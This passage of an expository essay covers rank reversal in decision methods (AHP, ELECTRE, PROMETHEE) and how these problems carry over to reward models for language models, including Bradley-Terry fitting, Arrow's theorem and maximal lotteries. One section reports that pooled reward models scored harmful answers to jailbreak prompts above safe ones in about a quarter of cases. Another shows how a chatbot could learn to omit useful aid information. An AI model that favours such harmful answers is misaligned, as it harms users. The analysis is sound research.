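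A low consistency ratio doesn't guarantee that the priorities agree with the answers. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (Mazurek and Calvo, 2025) takes an example from a NASA manual, in which astronauts compared 20 features of a space habitat. The astronauts said only which feature in a pair was more important, and the analysts counted each preference as a ratio of 2 and each tie as 1. For the first six features, the consistency ratio is 0.08. The astronauts judged a table more important than trash removal, but the eigenvector gives trash removal the higher priority, 0.1632 to 0.1615. If each preference counts as 6 instead of 2, the table has the higher priority.

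The order depends on the choice of 2, which is awkward because that choice was arbitrary. However, the order changes only at a value between 3 and 4, where the consistency ratio is already over the limit. At 6, the ratio is about 0.6. The main alternative to the eigenvector is the geometric mean of each row of the matrix, which ties the two features whatever number the analysts use.

*Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons* (Furtado and Johnson, 2026) measures how often priorities contradict direct judgments in 50,000 random matrices of each size.

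| Number of alternatives | Pairs the eigenvector puts in the opposite order | Pairs the geometric mean puts in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 34% | 31% |
| 10 | 42% | 37% |

Some contradictions are unavoidable, because any strict ranking contradicts at least one comparison in a cycle. With three alternatives, a quarter of random sets of comparisons form a cycle, but this accounts for only about 8 of the 22 percentage points. Real answers are more consistent than random ones, so contradictions are probably much rarer in practice.

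### Belton and Gear's rank reversal

The analyst combines the criteria by rescaling the priorities on each one to sum to one, then taking a weighted average. The weights come from similar questions about how many times more important one criterion is than another. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that this procedure can produce *rank reversal*, in which adding an alternative reverses the order of the others.

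Their example has three equally weighted criteria and perfectly consistent answers. The ratios A:B:C are 1:9:1 on the first criterion, 9:1:1 on the second and 8:9:1 on the third. They then add D, an exact copy of B.

| Criterion | A | B | C | A, with D added | B, with D added | C, with D added | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
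| 3 | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.056 | 0.296 | 0.333 | 0.037 | 0.333 |
| Average | 0.451 | 0.470 | 0.079 | 0.365 | 0.289 | 0.057 | 0.289 |

B is best without D and A is best with it, although none of the ratios between A and B has changed. Rescaling causes this reversal. On criterion 1, the ratios add up to 11 without D and 20 with it, so B's lead over A shrinks from 8/11 to 8/20. On criterion 2, the total rises only from 11 to 12, so A's lead over B shrinks from 8/11 to 8/12. The copy, D, is strong where B is strong, so it reduces B's advantages more than A's. In effect, adding D changes the trade-off between the two criteria, even though their weights are still equal.

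Patrick Harker and Luis Vargas objected that D is an exact copy, and James Dyer replied with an example that uses a near copy. In *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) also object that a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 9 and their reciprocals doesn't allow the ratio 9:8. Neither objection removes the problem. When Peng and colleagues use only permitted answers, B leads A by 0.464 to 0.457. After they add an alternative slightly worse than B on criteria 1 and 3, A leads B by 0.373 to 0.290.

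Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella, in *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, estimated how often such reversals happen. They drew random scores from 1 to 9 for four alternatives on five criteria, ranked the alternatives, removed one and ranked the rest again. Over 100,000 trials with varying weights, the order of the remaining three changed, at the top or lower down, in about 23 per cent of cases when the criteria had nearly equal weights. Reversals became rarer as the weight was concentrated on fewer criteria, and cannot happen when one criterion has all the weight. The judgments were perfectly consistent, so a better consistency ratio would not have prevented the reversals.

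### The defence and the repairs

Saaty thought some reversals were justified. According to Mazurek and Calvo, he and Vargas argued that a new alternative may legitimately change the context of a decision. For example, a buyer who wants an unusual car may like a model less after seeing another just like it. In *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, Saaty holds that the ranking of independent alternatives must stay the same unless adding or deleting alternatives also adds or deletes criteria and changes judgments.

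This is a reasonable principle, but it doesn't justify Belton and Gear's reversal. If the buyer cares about rarity, rarity is a criterion, and the copy changes how the cars score on it. In the example, no criterion or judgment changed, and the method would reverse the order even for a buyer who did not care about rarity. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* takes the middle position that the reversal does not by itself invalidate the method but makes it necessary to identify the situations that suit it.

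Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, attribute the error to the weights. If the priorities on a criterion sum to one, its weight applies to the alternatives' combined total on that criterion. Adding D increases this total by a different proportion on each of the three criteria, so the weights should change too. Multiplying them by 20/11, 12/11 and 27/18 and rescaling them to sum to one gives about 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34. B then leads A again, by 0.320 to 0.307, in the same ratio as before D was added.

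Saaty and Vargas's own fix, the *ideal mode*, divides the priorities on each criterion by the highest one, so the best alternative on that criterion scores 1. A then averages 0.667 and B 0.704. Adding D, a copy of B, doesn't change these averages because it cannot raise the highest priority on any criterion.

However, the ideal mode fails when a new alternative is the best on some criterion. Suppose E is a third better than B on criterion 1 and no better than C on the other two. B's score on criterion 1 falls to 0.75, and A now beats B by 0.657 to 0.620, even though E averages only 0.407. The analyst can prevent this by keeping B as the reference on criterion 1 and giving E a score above 1. Wedley and Wijnmalen describe this approach, in which the weights refer to particular alternatives and stay fixed when others are added or removed.

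Another fix is to replace the weighted average with a weighted product, which gives the same order however the analyst rescales each criterion. For Belton and Gear's ratios, the products are 72 for A and 81 for B, with or without D. In their simulations, Fedrizzi and colleagues moved from the weighted average towards the product and found that reversals became steadily rarer.

Removing a criterion can also cause a reversal, even if all the alternatives tie on it. Wedley and Wijnmalen discuss an example by Finan and Hurley in which two main criteria have weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and are divided into sub-criteria. Two alternatives tie on a sub-criterion that accounts for 60 per cent of the first main criterion. Removing that sub-criterion changes their scores from 0.477 and 0.523 to 0.51 and 0.49, because the two sub-criteria that remain under the first main criterion now share its whole weight,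 and the weight of each rises from 0.11 to 0.275. Such a reversal cannot happen if all the criteria are on one level, because removing one then leaves the ratios between the other weights unchanged.

### Concordance and veto in ELECTRE

Bernard Roy developed the first ELECTRE method in the 1960s. It compares alternatives in pairs instead of giving each one an overall score. An alternative x *outranks* y if there are good enough grounds for saying that x is at least as good as y. *Optimization by Hybridization of a Genetic Algorithm with the PROMOTHEE Method* (2020) defines the *concordance* of x over y as the total weight of the criteria on which x is at least as good as y. The weights sum to one, and for x to outrank y, the concordance must reach a level that the analyst chooses, such as 0.6.

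*Discordance* measures how strongly the other criteria count against x outranking y. If y's lead over x on any criterion reaches that criterion's *veto threshold*, x does not outrank y, no matter how many other criteria favor x.

If we apply this to the three driving policies, with equal weights and the engineers' grades from terrible to excellent, the concordance is 2/3 for A over B, for B over C and for C over A. The largest leads against these three claims are B's four grades over A on speed, C's four over B on safety and A's two over C on comfort.

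| Concordance level | Veto threshold | A over B | B over C | C over A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | outranks | outranks | outranks | a cycle |
| 0.7 | none | no | no | no | no pair ranked |
| 0.6 | four grades | vetoed | vetoed | outranks | C above A, B unranked |

Raising the concordance level removes the cycle but leaves all three pairs unranked. The veto threshold also removes the cycle, but it leaves B unranked against both A and C. It works only because some of the leads are large. If every lead in the cycle were just one or two grades, the same threshold would leave the cycle intact.

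ELECTRE I, the original version, is used to select a shortlist of alternatives rather than rank them all. No member of the shortlist may outrank another, and each alternative left out must be outranked by at least one member. With the veto threshold, the shortlist is B and C. The cycle has no such shortlist, because in any pair of its policies one outranks the other, and no single policy outranks both of the others. Analysts usually treat the alternatives in a cycle as tied.

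Later versions also handle small differences. *Generalised framework for multi-criteria method selection* (2018) notes that ELECTRE III has *indifference* and *preference thresholds* as well as vetoes. If y's lead over x on a criterion is within the indifference threshold, the criterion fully supports the claim that x is at least as good as y. Beyond that threshold, support falls gradually as the lead grows, until it reaches zero at the preference threshold. A carmaker could use these thresholds to keep a difference of one collision in a simulated test from counting as a clear lead in safety.

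If the weights and thresholds are fixed, whether x outranks y depends only on those two alternatives. The outranking relation therefore satisfies Arrow's independence condition, but it need not be complete or transitive. A carmaker who needs a full ranking has to add a further step, which can make the order of x and y depend on the other alternatives.

### Net flows in PROMETHEE

Jean-Pierre Brans, Philippe Vincke and Bertrand Mareschal developed PROMETHEE, which includes such a step. For each criterion k, a *preference function* Pₖ turns the lead of x over y into a number from 0 for no preference to 1 for a strict preference. The weighted total over all the criteria is

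π(x, y) = w₁P₁(x, y) + … + wₖPₖ(x, y).

The *leaving flow* of an alternative x is the average of π(x, y) over all its rivals y, and its *entering flow* is the average of π(y, x). Its *net flow* is the leaving flow minus the entering flow. *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) distinguishes PROMETHEE I, which gives a partial order, from PROMETHEE II, which ranks all the alternatives by net flow. PROMETHEE I leaves two alternatives unranked relative to each other if one has the higher leaving flow and the other has the lower entering flow.

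Each policy's net flow is a single number, so ranking policies by net flow cannot produce a cycle. Suppose any lead in the engineers' table counts as 1, however small. Each policy then has a leaving flow of 1/2 and an entering flow of 1/2, so all three tie with a net flow of zero. With this preference function and equal weights, net flows rank the policies in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method that gives each option points for its place in each ranking.

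PROMETHEE II avoids the cycle by violating independence. Suppose the carmaker adds a policy that is slightly worse than A on every criterion and comes directly below it in each ranking. The net flows become 0.33 for A, 0.11 for C, −0.11 for B and −0.33 for the new policy. Adding a policy that nobody should choose has broken the tie between the other three, because A beats it on three criteria, C on two and B on only one.

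Adding options can overturn a strict lead in the same way. If the speed ranking is C, B, A instead of B, C, A, then C starts with a net flow of 0.33 and A with zero. After the carmaker adds two slightly worse versions of A, A's net flow rises to 0.50 and C's stays at 0.33.

These reversals depend on the preference functions. If every function is proportional to the size of the lead over the whole range of scores, then

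net flow of x − net flow of y = (π(x, y) − π(y, x)) × n/(n − 1),

where n is the number of alternatives. The order of x and y then depends only on their own scores, and the method gives the same ranking as a weighted sum. For the engineers' grades, counted from 1 to 5, that ranking is C, B, A. Thresholds make the functions nonlinear, so they can make the order of two alternatives depend on a third. An analyst who wants small leads to count for nothing therefore has to accept that risk.

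People also use PROMETHEE II outside traditional decision analysis. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks* (2026), for example, includes it among methods for ranking models that convert text into numbers.

### How often the methods disagree

*Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) claims that virtually every method is subject to some type of rank reversal. To examine how often this happens, Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, reproduced 27 worked examples from 20 published methods and ran three tests that Wang and Triantaphyllou proposed in 2008.

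| Test | Examples that failed |
|---|---|
| Make each losing alternative somewhat worse and check that the winner stays the same. | 1 of 27 |
| Apply the method to each pair separately and check that the results do not form a cycle. | 4 of 27 |
| Check that the ranking from these separate pairs is the same as the original ranking. | 13 of 27 |

Most of the additional failures in the last test came from examples whose pairwise results formed a valid ranking that differed from the original. Many of the methods calculate their scales or reference points from all the alternatives, so comparing only two can give a different result.

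The examples come from the original papers, which used them to show how their methods work, so they were not picked for being difficult, but they are not a random sample of real decisions either. The methods Cabral and colleagues name include TOPSIS, which ranks alternatives by their distance from an ideal and a worst possible alternative, but not the analytic hierarchy process, ELECTRE or PROMETHEE. The stability of the winners is also less reassuring than it looks, because the test only made the losers slightly worse and never added a strong new alternative.

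Cabral and colleagues used TOPSIS to rank nine cryptocurrencies on six criteria based on past prices and trading volumes. Bitcoin stayed first whenever they made one of the others worse. But when they compared the cryptocurrencies two at a time, BNB beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ethereum and Ethereum beat BNB, so there was no clear runner-up.

Different methods can also give different results on the same data. In 1989, Triantaphyllou and Mann assessed four methods, including two versions of the analytic hierarchy process, on two criteria, then used the methods themselves to choose the best of the four. Each method they tried ranked another method first.

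Researchers disagree about how much reversals matter. Wang and Triantaphyllou regard them as irregularities that a reliable method should not have. José Figueira and Bernard Roy replied in defence of ELECTRE that ordinal data leave some margins poorly determined, and that decision analysis does not discover a true ranking that already exists. Their reply is persuasive when the criteria leave two alternatives close or hard to compare, but it does not apply to a reversal like Belton and Gear's, where the ratios and weights determine an order and only the rescaling changes it.

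## Pooling people and criteria into one learned score

Decision analysts usually keep the criteria separate until the last step. Machine learning researchers more often put all the comparisons into one data set, regardless of who made them or why, and fit a single score to each alternative. Companies that train language models do this to build a *reward model*, a program that scores new answers so that the language model can be trained to produce high-scoring ones.

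### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way to fit the scores comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each alternative i has a score uᵢ, and the probability that i beats j in a comparison is

P(i beats j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ)).

This probability depends only on the lead uᵢ − uⱼ, so we can write it as σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). A lead of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

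The *likelihood* of a set of scores is the probability that the model gives to the comparisons people actually made. If i beat j nᵢⱼ times, the logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of

nᵢⱼ log σ(uᵢ − uⱼ)

over all ordered pairs. The fitted scores are the ones that make this sum as large as possible.

Now suppose people compare every pair equally often, and i wins a share pᵢⱼ of its comparisons with j. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that for every alternative i

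Σ σ(uᵢ − uⱼ) = Σ pᵢⱼ,

where both sums run over all the other alternatives j. Each alternative therefore wins as often in the model as in the data. If we add one half to both sides, for an imaginary comparison of i with itself, the left side becomes the sum of σ(uᵢ − uⱼ) over the whole list of alternatives. That sum is larger for an alternative with a higher score, so alternatives with more wins in the data have higher fitted scores.

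Ordering alternatives by total wins is the *Borda count*. It is usually defined by giving an alternative one point for every alternative below it in each ranking, which is the same as one point for every pairwise win. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that reward models produce the same ordering, assuming unlimited data and a free choice of score for every alternative. The proof includes a small penalty on large scores, because an alternative that wins every comparison would otherwise have no finite best score.

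Fitted scores can fail to show a preference cycle. In the averaged matrix of the invented preference tensor, each of the three driving policies beats one rival with probability 0.53 and the other with probability 0.47. Each policy's win probabilities have the same total, so the fitted scores are equal.

### How a third alternative changes the order

Suppose five criteria rank A, B and C, and the comparisons include every pair on every criterion.

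| Rankings | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C | Fitted probability that A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three criteria rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Three criteria rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0.60 |

The two cases differ only in where two of the criteria place C. Every criterion ranks A and B in the same order in both cases, but their overall order reverses, so the Borda count violates independence. In the first case, A comes first on a majority of the criteria and still loses. The model estimates a 42 per cent chance that A beats B, although A won 60 per cent of their direct comparisons, because B beats C on every criterion and A beats C on only three.

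If the rankings come from people, raters can manipulate the result. In the same example, two raters whose true ranking is B, A, C can make B win by reporting B, C, A.

The choice of pairs matters too. If nobody compares A with C in the first case, the model puts A ahead of B with a probability of 0.60. The link with the Borda count holds only when people compare all pairs equally often. Otherwise, whoever selects the pairs can influence the order.

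### Combining criteria before or after people

When raters judge alternatives on several criteria, each rater can combine their judgments into an overall comparison before the analyst pools the data, or the analyst can pool the separate judgments directly. For example, suppose five raters compare A with B on three criteria, and each prefers overall the alternative they judge better on more criteria.

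| Rater | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | B | B | B | A |

Three of the five raters favor A overall, yet B wins every criterion by three to two. This is the *Ostrogorski paradox*, named after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the five overall comparisons gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The same model fitted to the fifteen judgments on individual criteria, of which A wins six, gives B that same lead.

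The overall comparisons don't show that raters 4 and 5 favor B on all three criteria, while the other three raters favor A on only two. Averaging numerical scores with fixed criterion weights avoids this problem, because averaging over people first or over criteria first produces the same totals.

The paradox can occur only when the results are fairly close. If most raters favor A overall, each rater in that majority favors B on fewer than half of the criteria. B's average support across the criteria is then below 75 per cent, even if all the other raters favor B on every criterion. So if B's average support is 75 per cent or more, at most half of the raters can favor A overall.

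Smaller differences are probably common. In the driving study by Bhatia and colleagues, 70 per cent of people preferred the cautious policy to the fast one overall, but only 57 per cent preferred it when averaged over the five criteria. Some of that gap may be because passengers care less about quickness than about the other criteria.

Pooling judgments separately for each criterion makes more sense when raters are estimating facts, such as which car is quieter, because their errors tend to cancel out. When raters disagree about how much quietness matters, their overall comparisons of the cars reflect that disagreement, which their judgments on each criterion leave out.

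### Hidden reasons behind the comparisons

A pooled data set often doesn't record which criterion a rater had in mind. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the fitted score. This includes the unrecorded criterion, and it can also include the rater's identity or a lapse of attention.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. If the information is worth −1 to 80 per cent of users and 10 to the rest, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But answers that include it lose 80 per cent of the comparisons, so the reward model gives a higher score to answers that omit it.

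If the benefit were 2 instead of 10, the average would be −0.4 but the comparisons would be the same, so no method that uses only the comparisons can tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also show that, under mild conditions, the fitted order matches the order of average utility if hidden context adds independent random amounts, with the same distribution, to the utility of every alternative. Conflicting criteria usually break that condition, because the criteria conflict much more on some alternatives than on others.

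They then trained reward models on data from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had compared half of the pairs of responses for helpfulness and honesty, and the other half for harmlessness. The test used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data | Harmful answer scored above the safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
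| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute this to the Borda count, which lets a large lead in helpfulness make up for harm. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not strictly cover the experiment, since people did not compare every pair and the reward model could not fit each score independently.

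They also fitted a distribution of possible scores to each answer instead of a single score. With the pooled data, the answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 per cent for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data. A low figure can therefore reveal unrecorded context. Judging each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution reduced the 25.1 per cent in the table to 20.3 or 13.4 per cent, depending on the type of distribution, and lowered agreement on helpfulness by about two percentage points.

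### Scores computed from features

A reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes each score from *features*, numbers that describe the answer. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study what they call *linear social choice*, where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and every voter's ranking also comes from such a sum.

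Their main theorem is that Bradley-Terry scores can then violate weak Pareto. Their proof uses six alternatives, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. The following example works the same way.

| Alternative | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.502 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.315 |
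| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.001 |

Three of five criteria give feature 1 a weight of 1 and feature 2 a weight of 3, so they rank A, B, D, C. The other two give feature 1 a weight of −1 and ignore feature 2, so they rank D, C, B, A. All five put D ahead of C, but the fitted scores put C ahead of D.

To rank D ahead of C, the model would have to give feature 2 more than twice the weight of feature 1. The fitted weights are about 0.13 and 0.19, because they have to fit the other five pairs, whose features differ far more. C and D are so similar that their scores are almost equal under any weights, so ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the model's loss. Free scores would always rank D ahead of C, because an alternative that is ahead on every criterion gets more Borda points. D would have nine points and C four.

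The fitted order also violates *majority consistency*. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some set of weights can produce it, this condition requires the model to produce that ranking. Here that ranking is A, B, D, C.

In this example the mistake is harmless because C and D are nearly identical. Ge and colleagues prove that both failures can occur with any convex loss function that meets mild conditions, so replacing Bradley-Terry with another standard loss does not help. The theorem does not establish how often these failures occur or how much they matter in practice.

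One might instead penalize the model only for disagreeing with the majority on each pair. Ge and colleagues show that this restores majority consistency, but that every linear rule based only on majorities can violate weak Pareto. Sometimes no set of weights can produce the majority ranking, so the rule has to reverse at least one pair. Because the rule doesn't take the size of each majority into account, it may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees.

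Copeland's rule ranks alternatives by how many rivals each one beats by majority. The proposed rule uses these scores but considers only weights that respect every unanimous comparison. It gives first place to the alternative with the highest Copeland score among those that such weights can put first, then fills each later place the same way. This satisfies both conditions, and a computer can do it reasonably fast, but it requires knowing or estimating the majority for every pair and which pairs are unanimous.

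Hollender and Kraiczy argue that weak Pareto matters more when criteria replace voters, because large groups of raters are rarely unanimous, but a short list of principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, may well all rank a pair the same way. They prove that using more flexible scores does not guarantee weak Pareto. They construct violations for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two.

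However, their polynomial example uses d(d + 1) + 2 alternatives for degree d, so the counterexample must grow as the model becomes more flexible. For a fixed set of alternatives, a polynomial of high enough degree can produce any scores, so the fit is again the Borda count.

They also found that, under some further assumptions, linear scores satisfy weak Pareto if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two alternatives in each comparison are always the same distance apart. Majority consistency can still fail. Real answers are not so evenly spread, but developers could select or reweight comparisons to come closer to this ideal.

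### More detailed features and cycles

Features also determine which answers a reward model can tell apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure how much worse a reward model predicts the pooled comparisons than someone who knew the true probability for every pair. They split this excess loss into two parts. The *embedding loss* arises because answers with the same features must get the same score. The *agreement cost* is the rest, and it cannot be zero if the probabilities that the model can distinguish form a cycle.

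Suppose that among three answers, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. To fit all three comparisons exactly, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score each winner log 2 above the loser. But the three score differences must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 1/2 for every comparison. Its excess loss is 0.057 per comparison, all of it agreement cost.

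If the features cannot distinguish the first answer from the third, then on average those two beat the second with probability 1/2. This hides the cycle, so the agreement cost is zero. But the model still predicts 1/2 for every comparison, and the same 0.057 now counts as embedding loss.

Dong and colleagues prove that as the features become more detailed, their measure of embedding error cannot rise and a lower bound on the contribution of cycles cannot fall. They do not prove that the contribution itself rises. In experiments with synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, they report that the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and that the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

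Adding more detailed features to coarse ones cannot worsen the best possible fit, because the model can still use any score that depends only on the coarse features. An intermediate minimum must therefore have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or a restriction on the scores.

### Loss functions for other voting rules

The Bradley-Terry loss for a comparison that i won is −log σ(uᵢ − uⱼ), which keeps growing as the model puts j further ahead. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace it with

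σ(−(uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ),

where τ is a small positive number. As τ approaches zero, this loss approaches 1 if the scores contradict the comparison and 0 if they agree with it. The total then counts disagreements, and the ranking with the fewest disagreements is the one chosen by *Kemeny's rule*. In both versions of the example with five criteria, Kemeny's rule ranks A, B, C, so moving C does not affect the result.

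An and colleagues prove that, as τ shrinks, the best scores lead to a ranking with the fewest disagreements of any ranking the model can produce. This does not solve the problem for linear scores, where Ge and colleagues found that Kemeny's rule can violate weak Pareto. Training may also be harder, because the slope of the new loss is close to zero when the model is confidently wrong, so such mistakes produce almost no correction.

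The evidence for their other loss, meant to reproduce Copeland's rule, is weaker. They prove that it favors the majority's choice when there is only one pair, and that a smoothed count of wins approaches an ordinary count. But the model's own scores determine those wins, so neither result shows that minimizing the loss over all pairs gives Copeland's ranking. If the loss is close to a step function and its penalty on large scores is negligible, it also counts disagreements, so it leads to Kemeny's rule instead.

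The experiments used synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives and gave each alternative its own score. The Kemeny loss produced rankings much closer to Kemeny's than Bradley-Terry did, but this does not show how it would perform in a large reward model.

### Where Arrow's theorem applies to reward models

Fitting free Bradley-Terry scores to complete rankings, with a small penalty on large scores, is an aggregation rule in Arrow's sense. It produces a ranking for every profile and satisfies weak Pareto, and no criterion is a dictator when there are at least two equally weighted criteria. By Arrow's theorem, it must then violate independence of irrelevant alternatives when there are three or more alternatives.

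Linear scores can produce only some rankings, so Arrow's unrestricted domain condition does not hold. With a single feature, each criterion ranks the alternatives in one order or its reverse, and following the majority of criteria satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions. With two or more features, Arrow's impossibility usually holds again. If three alternatives do not lie on a straight line in feature space, each of their six strict rankings can be produced by some set of weights. If no three alternatives lie on a line, Arrow's proof applies to every group of three, and because the groups overlap, the same criterion is the dictator in all of them.

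Arrow's theorem does not imply the Pareto violations that Ge and colleagues found. Their modified Copeland rule avoids these violations by excluding any weights that contradict a unanimous comparison. Both this rule and the method that violates Pareto can violate independence, so independence does not distinguish them.

Arrow's theorem applies to reward models in actual use mostly by analogy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes such systems as "mathematically analogous" to social choice. Raters usually compare a few pairs of answers each, often to different prompts, so they don't provide the complete rankings that the theorem assumes. Independence also makes little sense for these models. A reward model that satisfied it would have to ignore all other comparisons when ordering two answers, and would have no basis for ordering a pair that nobody had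 compared.

Dong and colleagues cite Arrow's theorem but measure a different obstacle, Condorcet's paradox, which affects any model that gives each answer a single score. If the pooled preferences form a cycle, developers can keep the preference matrix itself and use it to choose a lottery over the answers.

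## Choosing by lottery: the von Neumann winner

Game theory offers a way to choose directly from the preference matrix, without first scoring each alternative. The result is a lottery over the alternatives that no alternative beats more than half the time. The matrix can come from overall comparisons or from a weighted average of the criteria.

### The preference game

Two players each name an alternative without knowing the other's choice. If the first names i and the second names j, the first player's payoff is P(i, j), the probability that people prefer i to j, and the second player gets the rest. Players can also choose by lottery. If the first uses lottery p and the second uses lottery q, the first player's average payoff is

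P(p, q) = Σ pᵢqⱼP(i, j),

where the sum runs over all pairs of alternatives.

One player's gain is always the other's loss. Such a game has a value v, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. The first player has a lottery that guarantees at least v, and the second has one that holds the first player to at most v and so guarantees at least 1 − v. The players have the same options, and swapping their choices swaps their payoffs, so both can guarantee the same amount. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2.

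So there is always a lottery that beats every alternative at least half the time, if we count an alternative as beating itself half the time. This lottery is the *von Neumann winner*, also known as a *maximal lottery*. The argument doesn't assume transitivity, so it works even when the preferences form a cycle.

### Computing the winner

Suppose people's preferences between three driving policies are as follows.

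| Row preferred to column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A beats B by a margin of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, B beats C by 0.4 and C beats A by 0.6. In a cycle of three, each alternative's probability in the winning lottery is proportional to the margin between the other two. The proportions for A, B and C are therefore 0.4 : 0.6 : 0.2, which gives probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. We can check this lottery against each alternative:

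- Against A: 1/3 × 0.5 + 1/2 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.5
- Against B: 1/3 × 0.6 + 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.3 = 0.5
- Against C: 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.5

These probabilities do not measure quality. A has the lowest average win rate, and Bradley-Terry scores would put it last, with B and C tied. But the lottery gives A twice the probability of C, because A is the only policy that beats B. Improving a policy can even reduce its probability. If C beat A 90 per cent of the time instead of 80, C's probability would fall from 1/6 to 1/7, because a smaller share of C would be enough to keep A from beating the lottery.

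For more alternatives, a computer can find the lottery by linear programming, choosing the probabilities pᵢ that maximize v subject to Σ pᵢP(i, j) ≥ v for every alternative j. If one alternative beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. In the engineers' table, where each policy beats one rival on two of the three criteria, each policy gets a probability of one third.

Several people discovered this lottery independently. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, trace it to Germain Kreweras, who in 1965 proposed a version that depends only on which alternative wins each pair. That version would give A, B and C a one-third chance each in the example above. Peter Fishburn's 1984 version also uses the size of each majority. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, introduced the name "von Neumann winner". They were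 studying systems such as search engines, which can learn from users' choices between two lists of results. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that one option beats all the others, which is regularly false in real data.

### Copies and merged groups

*Clones* are alternatives that appear consecutively in every ranking. A rule is *cloning-consistent* if adding clones of one alternative does not change the probabilities of the others. The Borda count fails this test in the earlier example where the position of C decided between A and B. Three criteria ranked A, B, C and two ranked B, C, A, so C is a clone of B. Adding C changes the Borda winner from A to B, but the von Neumann winner is A with or without C.

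To see why adding clones does no harm, take a winning lottery and replace B with a lottery over B's clones that wins among the clones alone. The new lottery does as well as the old one against alternatives outside the group, because they compare with every clone in the same way. Against any clone, the rest of the lottery does as well as it did against B, and the clone part wins at least half the time.

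The same reasoning applies to policy E, which is slightly worse than A on every criterion. When the carmaker added E, PROMETHEE II broke the tie between A, B and C. The von Neumann winner still assigns those three a probability of one third each and E a probability of zero.

Clones are common in language-model training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that a model can word the same answer in many slightly different ways, so a reward model's scores can depend on how many versions happen to be in the data.

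Another desirable property is *population-consistency*. If the same lottery wins among weekday passengers and among weekend passengers, it should win among all passengers. The von Neumann winner satisfies this because the win rates for the combined group are weighted averages of those for the two groups.

Brandl and Brandt prove that no rule can be both population-consistent and cloning-consistent without using lotteries. They also consider a stronger requirement, *composition-consistency*, under which clones must divide the original's probability as they would if they were the only alternatives. Maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both this and population-consistency, given some technical conditions and an unlimited supply of possible alternatives. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) contains the original version of this theorem and presents it as one possible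 resolution of the old dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Population-consistency is characteristic of Borda's method, and Condorcet's principle was to choose any alternative that beats all the others.

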